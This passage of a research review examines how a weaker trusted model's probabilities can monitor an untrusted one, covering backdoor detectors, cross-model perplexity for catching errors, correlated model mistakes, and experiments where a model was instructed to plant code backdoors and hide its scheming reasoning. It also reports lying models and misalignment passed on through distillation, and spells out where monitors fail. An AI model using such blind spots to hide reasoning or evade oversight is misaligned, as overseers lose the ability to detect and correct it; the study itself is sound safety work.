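Refusals may survive for a similar reason. Many trusted models sometimes refuse requests too, so they may give the first words of a refusal a probability above 5%. After those words, both models can easily predict the rest of the refusal. The 2026 tests do not contradict this, because their payload was a fixed sentence unrelated to the user's request.

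A poorly matched trusted model can also do harm when there is no attack. Yuan and colleagues used one that had been fine-tuned on a different task, sorting news articles by topic. With this model, CleanGen lowered accuracy on clean inputs in all three tasks they tested. The largest drop was from 84.8% to 56.8%, on a two-label task where guessing would get about 50%. CleanGen must have replaced many correct answers with the trusted model's wrong ones. A monitor using the same pair of models would have raised an alarm each time.

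### CleanGen as an alarm

The most direct evidence on alarms comes from *ConfGuard*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned CleanGen into a detector. They generated each reply with and without CleanGen and flagged it if the two versions differed greatly in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. They compared this with their own detector, also called ConfGuard, which needs no second model. The table shows averages over five attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the payload was a command that downloads and runs a program.

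| Dataset | CleanGen: true positives | CleanGen: false positives | ConfGuard: true positives | ConfGuard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 94% | 16% | 99% | 2% |
| UltraChat (conversations) | 71% | 2% | 99% | 5% |
| CommonsenseQA (general-knowledge questions) | 80% | 54% | 97% | 8% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that CleanGen's false alarms on CommonsenseQA came from differences between the two models in size and fine-tuning data. If so, the capability gap was at least part of the cause. The low false-alarm rate on UltraChat fits this explanation if the trusted model was trained with the original recipe, which uses mostly UltraChat data.

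The type of payload mattered too. On UltraChat, CleanGen caught 71% of the replies containing the malicious command but only about 16% of those recommending a web page. A sentence inviting the reader to click a link is much closer to normal chatbot output than a command is. However, this detector uses a comparison of meaning as well as token ratios, so the 16% figure doesn't prove that the ratios were low.

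When used as a detector, CleanGen also took 2.42 times the normal response time, probably because Wang and colleagues needed both versions of each reply. The second model used about 7 gigabytes of extra memory.

### Looking for unusual confidence instead

ConfGuard uses only the untrusted model's probabilities. It raises an alarm when the model generates more than ten tokens in a row, each with a probability above 0.99.

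The idea depends on how often the same text appears in training. A poisoned dataset may repeat one target sentence thousands of times, while each ordinary reply appears only a few times. The model therefore memorises the target sentence and, once it has started writing it, assigns very little probability to any other continuation. Ordinary writing usually reaches a point within a few words where it could reasonably continue in several ways.

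ConfGuard increased response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. It uses only the probability of each token the model writes, so it works with any API that returns those values. It has no second model, so the capability gap between trusted and untrusted models can't cause false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also tried applying the threshold to the perplexity of the whole window instead of to each token. This caught about as many attacks but had a higher false alarm rate, at 5.2% instead of 1.7% on SIQA and 12.1% instead of 7.8% on CommonsenseQA. Averaging can hide a single uncertain token, which is good evidence that the model is not reciting.

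ConfGuard's main weakness is that its test suits only fixed target sentences. A backdoor that criticizes a politician in new words each time need not produce a long run of near-certain tokens, and a one-word wrong label is too short to produce one. CleanGen handled the politician backdoor well, but not the wrong label. ConfGuard would probably also miss a model that composes a new lie for each situation, because those lies need not contain such a run.

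Confidence also has harmless causes. False-positive rates on CommonsenseQA averaged 19% for a Qwen model and reached 60% in one setting. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because Qwen had already trained on similar questions. Their tests stopped each reply at 50 tokens. A long transcript would give a model many more chances to produce a run of high-confidence tokens, particularly when copying a file or reproducing a standard software licence.

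The two approaches could be combined by using ConfGuard to pick out runs of high-confidence tokens and a trusted model to score only those runs. The ratio would be high for a malicious command that only the untrusted model has memorised, but low for a licence that both models have memorised. This would also save computation, since the trusted model would read only a small part of the output. None of these papers tested the combination.

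### Comparing a model with itself

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) also uses a ratio of probabilities, but computes both with the same model. It is designed to detect manipulated prompts that lead an otherwise normal model through false reasoning to a wrong answer. STAR scores the model's reasoning twice, once with the prompt and once without. A high ratio means that the prompt made an otherwise improbable line of reasoning likely.

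The model already computed the first set of probabilities when it wrote the reply, so STAR needs only one extra forward pass. STAR then combines the log ratios into a running total called CUSUM (cumulative sum). At each token, it adds the log ratio, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 1 nat, for example, log ratios of 0.5, 3, 2, 0.2 and 4 give running totals of 0, 2, 3, 2.2 and 5.2. STAR raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It ignores the first few tokens because their probabilities without the prompt are unreliable.

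A monitor with two models could use the same running total to avoid dilution. Suppose the log ratios of harmless tokens average 0.1 nats, and five suspicious tokens in a row each have a log ratio of 4.38 nats. If the monitor subtracts an allowance of 1 nat per token, the harmless tokens tend to pull the total back towards zero, while the five suspicious ones raise it by 16.9 nats, whatever the length of the reply. If the five tokens were far apart, the total would usually return to zero between them.

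Park and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.989 and 1.000 on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, for every combination of three attacks and five sets of reasoning problems. Choosing a threshold was harder. For one attack on Qwen3, the AUROC on school mathematics problems was 0.9997, but the F1 score was only 0.61. The scores separated backdoored outputs from the others almost perfectly, so the threshold was probably in the wrong place for that attack.

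STAR was not designed for backdoors planted in a model during training. The same comparison might detect some of them, since the attacker's text should be improbable until the trigger appears in the prompt. But a useful answer can also depend heavily on the prompt, which raises the ratio for a harmless reason. For example, if a user mentions the program Vault, the name becomes far more probable in the reply than it would be without the prompt.

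Adding a trusted model may not help when the attack manipulates the prompt. Park and colleagues note that CleanGen needs a clean counterpart to a tampered model, but these attacks leave the model unchanged. A trusted model that reads the same prompt may follow the same false reasoning and give it a high probability. The two models would then agree, so a monitor based on their disagreement would not flag the output.

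## Does the signal catch wrong answers?

Flagging answers to which a second model assigns low probability catches some wrong answers, including ones that the first model gave confidently. It helps most on multiple-choice questions and adds little on trivia. However, in the main tests, the second model was always at least as accurate as the first, whereas a trusted monitor is usually weaker. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, which disagreement can't reveal.

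### Surprise and uncertainty

The main evidence comes from Gorbett and Jana, who call the model that answers a question the generator and the model that checks the answer the verifier. In monitoring, the generator would be the untrusted model and the verifier the trusted one. The verifier's forward pass over the question and answer gives two scores. Cross-model perplexity is the verifier's perplexity on the answer, and measures how unlikely the answer's tokens are according to the verifier. Cross-model entropy is the entropy of the verifier's next-token predictions, averaged over the answer's tokens, and measures how uncertain those predictions are.

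Suppose only three years are possible in their example, where the generator wrongly answers "1942". This table gives invented probabilities for three verifiers.

| Verifier | 1941 (right) | 1942 (given) | 1943 | Surprisal of "1942" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Has no idea | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Makes the same mistake | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

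If the generator learned the wrong date in training, it gives "1942" a high probability, and its surprisal and entropy are as low as they would be for a date it had learned correctly. Its own probabilities therefore would not reveal the error. A verifier with different training may have learned the right date, in which case it would give "1942" a low probability.

When the answer is a single token, cross-model entropy doesn't depend on the answer, because the verifier makes its prediction before receiving that token. The first verifier's entropy would still be 0.39 if the generator had correctly answered 1941. Entropy can therefore identify questions that are hard for the verifier, but not a wrong one-token answer to an easy question.

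### Results on four sets of questions

Gorbett and Jana used seven small models from five families: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion, Gemma 3 with 270 million, and Mistral and OLMo 3 with 7 billion each. They tested 14 or 15 pairs of models on each of four question sets, using up to 2,000 questions per set. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. TriviaQA counts as two sets because the models answered its questions both with and without a passage to read. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, which the models solved step by step.

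This table shows how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones, as a mean AUROC over the pairs.

| Questions | Generator's entropy | Generator's perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passages | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passages | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
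| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity did better than the generator's entropy for 12 of the 15 pairs. On TriviaQA, the second model added little or nothing. When a model fails to recall a fact, its own uncertainty is often high. With open answers, unlike multiple choice, a verifier may also give a right answer a low probability because of its wording. For example, it might give "NYC" a low probability if it assigned most of the probability to "New York City".

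No score did well on GSM8K. When Gorbett and Jana scored only the final number instead of averaging over the whole solution, the mean AUROC over eight pairs fell from 0.663 to 0.618, so averaging doesn't seem to be the cause. A verifier given a mistaken calculation may well predict the wrong total that follows from it. The same could happen with an AI agent's transcript, where the reasoning that led to a bad decision may make that decision predictable.

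The clearest evidence about confident errors comes from OLMo's answers on MMLU, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama as verifier. When only OLMo was wrong, cross-model perplexity averaged 154 times its level when both models were right, while OLMo's own entropy hardly changed. But that was only about nine times the average over the other three outcomes (both right, both wrong, and only the verifier wrong), which implies that cross-model perplexity averaged roughly 25 times the both-right level when the verifier was wrong. So a verifier's own mistakes also raise cross-model perplexity, though a few extreme values can dominate these averages.

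### Asking the verifier, or having it answer

A monitor could ask the verifier whether the answer is right instead of reading its probabilities, or have the verifier answer the question itself and check whether the two answers match. Gorbett and Jana compared these methods on pairs where the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points. They also tried semantic entropy, which measures how much ten answers sampled from the generator vary in meaning.

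| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 | One forward pass |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 | One forward pass |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 | One forward pass |
| Compare with the verifier's answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 | One written answer |
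| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 | Ten written answers and comparisons of their meaning |

Asking barely helped to catch wrong answers except on GSM8K, and even that result is unstable. In a separate test of eight model pairs on GSM8K, asking had a mean AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than chance. When the larger Qwen checked the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the two tests gave AUROCs of 0.643 and 0.463, so details of the set-up seem to matter a lot.

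A model's probabilities are also a better guide to whether its own answers are right than the confidence it states in words. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) compared the two on 12 sets of questions. For Llama 2, the probability of its chosen answer had an average AUROC of 0.74, and its stated confidence had 0.55. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.64 for a perplexity score and 0.53 for stated confidence on two newer Llama models.

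Asking might work much better with a more capable trusted model that first writes out its reasoning. The verifiers in these results had at most 8 billion parameters, and they had no room to reason because the method read the probability of an immediate "Yes".

On GSM8K, the AUROC rose to 0.898 when the verifier wrote its own solution of up to 256 tokens before the comparison. The verifiers were also good at the task, with the larger Qwen solving 90% of the problems. On MMLU, writing an answer first barely helped, because the answer is a single letter and the forward pass already shows which letter the verifier ranks highest.

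Comparing answers is simple when each is a number or a letter. But two good programs or essays can differ in almost every line, and a monitor would then need another model to judge whether the differences matter. Cross-model perplexity avoids this step because it scores the text the generator wrote.

### How accurate must the verifier be?

Gorbett and Jana checked whether cross-model perplexity works better when the verifier is much more accurate than the generator. The rank correlation between the signal's AUROC and the difference in accuracy was +0.12 on MMLU, +0.63 on TriviaQA with passages and −0.22 on GSM8K. Only the TriviaQA correlation was statistically significant. They conclude that a verifier of similar ability from another family is enough for multiple-choice questions, but that open questions need a verifier with knowledge the generator lacks.

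The MMLU conclusion is weaker than it looks because the correlation of +0.12 leaves out the two pairs in which the models were almost equally accurate. Both pairs had an AUROC of only 0.58. Including them raises the correlation to about +0.32, but this is still not statistically significant with 15 pairs. Grouping the same MMLU results by verifier shows a clearer pattern.

| Verifier | Verifier's accuracy | Pairs | Mean AUROC of cross-model perplexity |
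|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 72% | 6 | 0.79 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 62% | 5 | 0.77 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 56% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 43% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 42% | 1 | 0.57 |

The lower rows are based on only four pairs. But the choice of generator doesn't explain the whole difference, since the signal's AUROC on Gemma's answers was 0.83 with the larger Qwen as verifier and 0.57 with the smaller one. The verifier's own accuracy seems to matter more than how much more accurate it is than the generator.

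Cross-model perplexity did worst when the larger Qwen checked Mistral's answers on TriviaQA with passages, with an AUROC of 0.42. A score below 0.5 means that the verifier usually assigned higher perplexity to right answers than to wrong ones. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they failed in the same way, perhaps because they lacked the same knowledge. But Mistral's own perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.30, while its entropy reached 0.85. Shared gaps in knowledge wouldn't explain such a difference between two scores from one model, so the wording or format of the answers may also have contributed.

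The verifier was at least as accurate as the generator in all of these pairs. None of them tested a weak trusted model monitoring a strong untrusted one, as a company might use it, and there is reason to expect worse results in that case. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and another gets 40%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on 640 of 1,000 questions, whichever one is the generator. The generator is wrong in 600 of those disagreements if it is the weak model, but in only 100 if it is the strong one, and the other 540 are then false alarms caused by the capability gap.

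Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark other models' multiple-choice tests. Each judge model underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong when it had got the question wrong itself. It overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as right.

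Probabilities can soften the problem, since an unsure weak model may spread its probability over several answers instead of confidently rejecting the right one. The most encouraging evidence on weaker models is from Shrivastava and colleagues. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they ranked its answers by how much probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer to the same question. They then removed answers, starting with the least confident, and averaged GPT-4's accuracy on the remaining answers over every possible cut-off. Random ranking would score 73.5%, GPT-4's overall accuracy. Ranking by GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%, and ranking by the confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 82.1%. Even the confidence of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which got only 47% of the questions right, did about as well as GPT-4's stated confidence or better.

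Shrivastava and colleagues explain this by noting that questions hard for one model tend to be hard for another. But the method does not use GPT-4's answer. The score is based on Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, so it would not change if GPT-4 deliberately gave a wrong answer to an easy question. A weak model's confidence can therefore indicate which questions a strong model is likely to find hard, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

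### Models often make the same mistakes

Language models' mistakes are far from independent, so two models agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a multiple-choice benchmark with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

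Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It starts from the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew one at random from its own distribution. It then corrects for the agreement we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

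CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both pick the right option 49% of the time and the same wrong option 3% of the time, for a total agreement of 52%. If their observed agreement is 70%, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

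Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers correct but only 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama was more accurate, at 51% against 41%.

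Choosing a trusted model from a different family should therefore help, but by less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

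The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing one model's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 has about the same effect, lowering it to 8.1%.

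Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers trained on each model's internal activations to obtain its verdicts. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered at least as much as their diversity, which is a problem for a monitor that relies on a weak model merely being different.

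They also measured how far we can trust agreement between models' text outputs. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On a set of simple factual statements, the share was under 3%. These models judged ready-made claims, so the figures might differ when one model checks text that another wrote.

A monitor can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On the same three datasets, this check showed that at least 2–11% of the claims both models accepted were false. The check misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

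### Do more models help?

A common alternative to using a second model is to ask the same model several times and trust answers that recur. This fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

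Answers from other models can expose some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) drew answers from five models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters and used another program to compare their meanings. Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the other models' answers. The model's own inconsistency is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which makes its answers look reliable. The disagreement between models is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and the total uncertainty is the sum of the two, 0.60.

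Across ten tasks, this total separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-consistency, with the same number of sampled answers. Disagreement between models was most informative when the first model was most consistent, which is when a warning is most useful. It worked best on tasks with one right answer, such as factual questions. But Hamidieh and colleagues chose models of similar ability and gave them equal weight, so their main results don't show what a group of weaker models could do.

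Adding more models soon stops helping because their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes by a standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the human annotators disagreed about many of the sentences.

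Majority voting can do worse than using one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When the majority is wrong, a monitor that compares a right answer with the majority's would raise a false alarm.

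Correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote could have produced the right answer to those problems. A monitor might still have flagged them, because it only needs the answers to differ, and models can give different wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics problem. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers, so models that all fail on them are more likely to agree.

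## Does the signal catch deception or hidden reasoning?

There is little evidence that a trusted model's probabilities reveal deception. In the experiment closest to this use, a larger model's scheming was harder for a smaller model to predict on average. However, the smaller model's perplexity barely separated honest from scheming reasoning once the incriminating passages were removed. Having the smaller model predict the next step in words worked much better, but that method relied on a judge as capable as the untrusted model.

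### A smaller model scores a larger one's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions, but a model may do some of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down. In *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model*, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested whether a smaller model could notice the missing steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the untrusted model, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, was the trusted one.

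Claude solved interview-level programming problems. In the scheming condition, Claude was also instructed to plant a backdoor in the code it wrote, so that the program would give a wrong answer on one secret input of Claude's choice. The experiment used four kinds of reasoning trace, where a trace is the written reasoning for one problem.

| Traces | How Ivanova and colleagues made them |
|---|---|
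| Honest | 473 traces from ordinary problem-solving |
| Scheming | 473 traces written under the backdoor instruction, minus 158 in which Claude failed to scheme |
| Randomly cut | Honest and scheming traces, with each line removed with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60% |
| Scheming-removed | Scheming traces from which Claude deleted segments mentioning a "back door", "side task" or "secret task" |

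The scheming-removed traces matter most for monitoring because anyone can catch explicit scheming by reading it. These traces stand in for the reasoning of a model that does not write down its plans. The deletions removed 26% of a trace on average, always stopped at the end of a sentence, and left the remaining words unchanged.

The first score was QwQ's perplexity on each trace. Ivanova and colleagues did not use the log-likelihood ratio, which would have required Claude's own probabilities.

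### Higher on average, but not case by case

Mean perplexity rose as the random cuts removed more text. It was 20% higher for scheming traces than for honest ones, or roughly 0.18 nats per token. Traces with the scheming removed fell between the two.

Ivanova and colleagues used perplexity to tell traces with the scheming removed from honest ones, and it did little better than chance. Individual traces varied so much that the distributions overlapped heavily.

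An example with invented numbers shows how a clear difference in averages can make a poor detector. Suppose perplexity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean is 2.5 for honest traces and 3.0 for scheming ones, which is 20% higher. The AUROC is then 0.76, and a threshold that flags 1% of honest traces catches only 9% of scheming ones. Averaging over 25 traces puts the difference at five standard errors, but only if the model schemes in all of them. If it schemes in 1% of traces, the average moves by 0.005, and a monitor would need about 40,000 traces for that shift to reach two standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues add that any small change to the prompt or to the model's weights could move the average.

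They also compared QwQ's perplexity with and without giving it the programming problem, and found little difference. This surprised them, and they had no good explanation. One possibility is that Claude restates the problem early in its reasoning, so the task soon appears in QwQ's context either way.

### Predicting the next step in words

The second method splits a trace into sentences. At each point, QwQ reads the prompt and the sentences so far, then predicts the next sentence. Claude reads the prediction and the finished reasoning, and judges whether the prediction captures the reasoning and intent of the real next step. A trace's score is the share of correct predictions, and a low score is suspicious. For example, a trace of 40 sentences with 30 correct predictions scores 0.75.

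For comparison, Ivanova and colleagues gave whole traces to Qwen3-8B and asked whether the reasoning had skipped any steps. It wrongly answered yes for 13% of the honest traces.

| Honest traces compared with | QwQ's perplexity | Next-step prediction | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly cut honest traces | Better than the yes/no question at some thresholds | Nearly perfect | Flags 31% of traces cut at the 20% rate |
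| Scheming-removed traces | Little better than chance | AUROC of 0.925 | Flags about half |

The yes/no question did better than perplexity on the traces with the scheming removed, using a model a quarter of the size. Qwen seems to have reacted to something odd in the remaining text, and probably not to the missing steps. It also flagged 52% of the uncut scheming traces, and removing the scheming changed that rate by only two percentage points.

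Next-step prediction may have done better than perplexity because the judge could ignore wording. An unexpected phrase raises perplexity even if QwQ predicted the idea behind it. Similarly, in detecting wrong answers to school mathematics problems, comparing two written solutions worked far better than using the verifier's probabilities.

The experiment that produced the AUROC of 0.925 used Claude to write the reasoning, delete the scheming and judge the predictions. A company could not copy this setup, because it can't rely on a model it suspects of scheming to be the judge. Ivanova and colleagues therefore propose using a second trusted model, more capable than the predictor, as the judge. A company without such a model would have to accept a weaker judge, which the experiment did not test. The method also needs far more computation than perplexity, since a trace of 100 sentences requires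 100 predictions and 100 judgments, while perplexity takes a single forward pass.

### Cut text and real concealment

Deleting sentences from finished text creates gaps that a model might never leave. For example, a trace might say "Let k be the number of pairs" and later use k in a formula. Deleting the first sentence leaves k undefined and makes it harder to predict. A model that reasons silently can avoid such gaps because it can take account of what it has and hasn't written.

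A commenter on the post by Ivanova and colleagues raised a similar objection, arguing that a scheming model that is already choosing to leave things out could probably keep the rest looking logical. The commenter suggested testing models on problems that they can solve without writing anything down and have some reason to hide, such as a decision influenced by bias. The commenter guessed that such cases would be harder to detect than cut text.

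Other research makes this objection more plausible. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can reason through several steps without writing them down. It also cites an experiment in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations long before a monitor could find it in the text. In such a case, the model may write smooth reasoning after it has settled on an answer.

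There are other reasons to be cautious about the 20% difference. QwQ saw at most the innocent programming task, never the instruction to plant a backdoor. A harmless instruction hidden from QwQ, such as to name every variable in Latin, might also have made Claude's reasoning harder to predict, but the experiment did not test this. Some scheming may also have survived the deletions, which would help explain why the scheming-removed traces still looked unusual. Ivanova and colleagues do not consider the leftover scheming a serious flaw, because the first models that learn to suppress their scheming may do so imperfectly too.

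They chose thresholds after seeing the scores. With the best threshold, next-step prediction perfectly separated scheming traces from randomly cut versions of them. This shows that a suitable threshold existed for one kind of coding problem, but not that anyone could have set it in advance. They conclude that companies should not adopt either method in its current form.

Unstated reasoning can also be looked for by measuring how much of its written reasoning a model needs. Wang et al., in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cut off a model's reasoning at various points, force it to answer and estimate the reward it would earn. A model that has found a shortcut can earn a high reward after writing very little. Suppose an honest model earns an average reward of 0.1 until it has written 80% of its reasoning and 0.9 after that, while a cheating model goes from 0.1 to 0.9 after only 10%. The area under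 the reward curve is 0.26 for the honest model and 0.82 for the cheating one. This approach outperformed monitors that read the reasoning, by over 65% against a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics and by over 30% against a 32-billion-parameter monitor in coding. It works even if the written reasoning reads smoothly, but it requires a task with a measurable reward and the ability to rerun the untrusted model.

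### Lies that are easy to predict

Claude schemed in this experiment because its instructions told it to. Detectors that work on lies of this kind can fail when the lying comes from training, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it when asked. One of their detectors used the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions, and two used its internal activations. These three had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest replies that a detector classifies correctly.)

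A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues used only models that stated their hidden beliefs in their reasoning.

None of these detectors compared two models' likelihoods, but such a comparison would have trouble detecting these lies. For example, one model acted on a trained belief that the user was female but, when asked about this, said it had no information about the user's gender. An honest model would say the same, so the comparison would miss the lie, as it would miss the dishonest "safe" in the code-review example.

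In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used a conversation to make models give a false answer a higher probability than the true one. They first showed the models several other questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. Many existing lie detectors based on internal activations failed on such cases because they had learned to recognise probable text instead of true text.

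von Klinski and colleagues studied each model's own probabilities, but a trusted model that read the same conversation would probably make the same shift. A monitor could instead score the reply without the misleading context. This would make the lie look more surprising, but it would have the same effect on any honest reply that depended on the context.

### When the trusted model is a copy

Ivanova and colleagues warn about using the small drafting model from speculative decoding as the trusted model. This choice is convenient because a company that uses speculative decoding already runs the small model alongside its large one, but the company may have trained the small model to imitate the large one (distillation). If the small model has also picked up the large model's deceptive habits, it will not assign a low likelihood to text that shows them.

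Distillation works directly against the signal. One common form trains the small model to minimise the KL divergence of the large model from the small one, which is the average log-likelihood ratio a monitor would measure on the large model's outputs.

Removing all the misbehaviour from the training text may not solve the problem, because a model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues first showed this with a "teacher" model that strongly preferred one animal. The teacher generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer the same animal.

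Misalignment can pass between models in a similar way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful responses, which raised its average rate of misaligned replies from 6.7% to 83.3%. They then used this model as a teacher, training fresh copies of the original on its replies to harmless prompts after filtering out misaligned ones. The table shows how often the trained students gave misaligned replies.

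| How the student learned | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| By imitating the teacher's replies | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| By matching the teacher's full distribution on those replies | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| By writing its own replies, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

A rough calculation, which treats "gives a misaligned reply" as a single event, shows that this could remove most of a monitor's signal. With the original Llama as the trusted model, the log-likelihood ratio for that event is log(83.3/6.7), or 2.5 nats. With the student trained on general prompts (last row), it is log(83.3/67.2), or 0.2 nats, although that student never trained on text the teacher wrote. With the student trained on mathematics problems, the ratio is still 1.2 nats, so the choice of training data makes a large difference.

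The teacher and students in that experiment began as the same model, whereas a trusted model would often be smaller and come from a different family. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested a case closer to this. Tang and Yen trained one version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to accept harm to people in pursuit of its goals and another to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and smaller student models were trained only on the correct answers. They then put each student in scenarios where it had to choose between its task and avoiding harm.

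| Student | Avoids harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher | Avoids harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 31% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 52% | 28% |

Part of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These were often ordinary words or formatting, so a person reading the answers would have had trouble spotting them. Leaving them out of training removed 59% of the difference for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. The effect was weaker overall with a Mistral model as the teacher, and Granite showed little sign of it. The Qwen3 teachers had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests.

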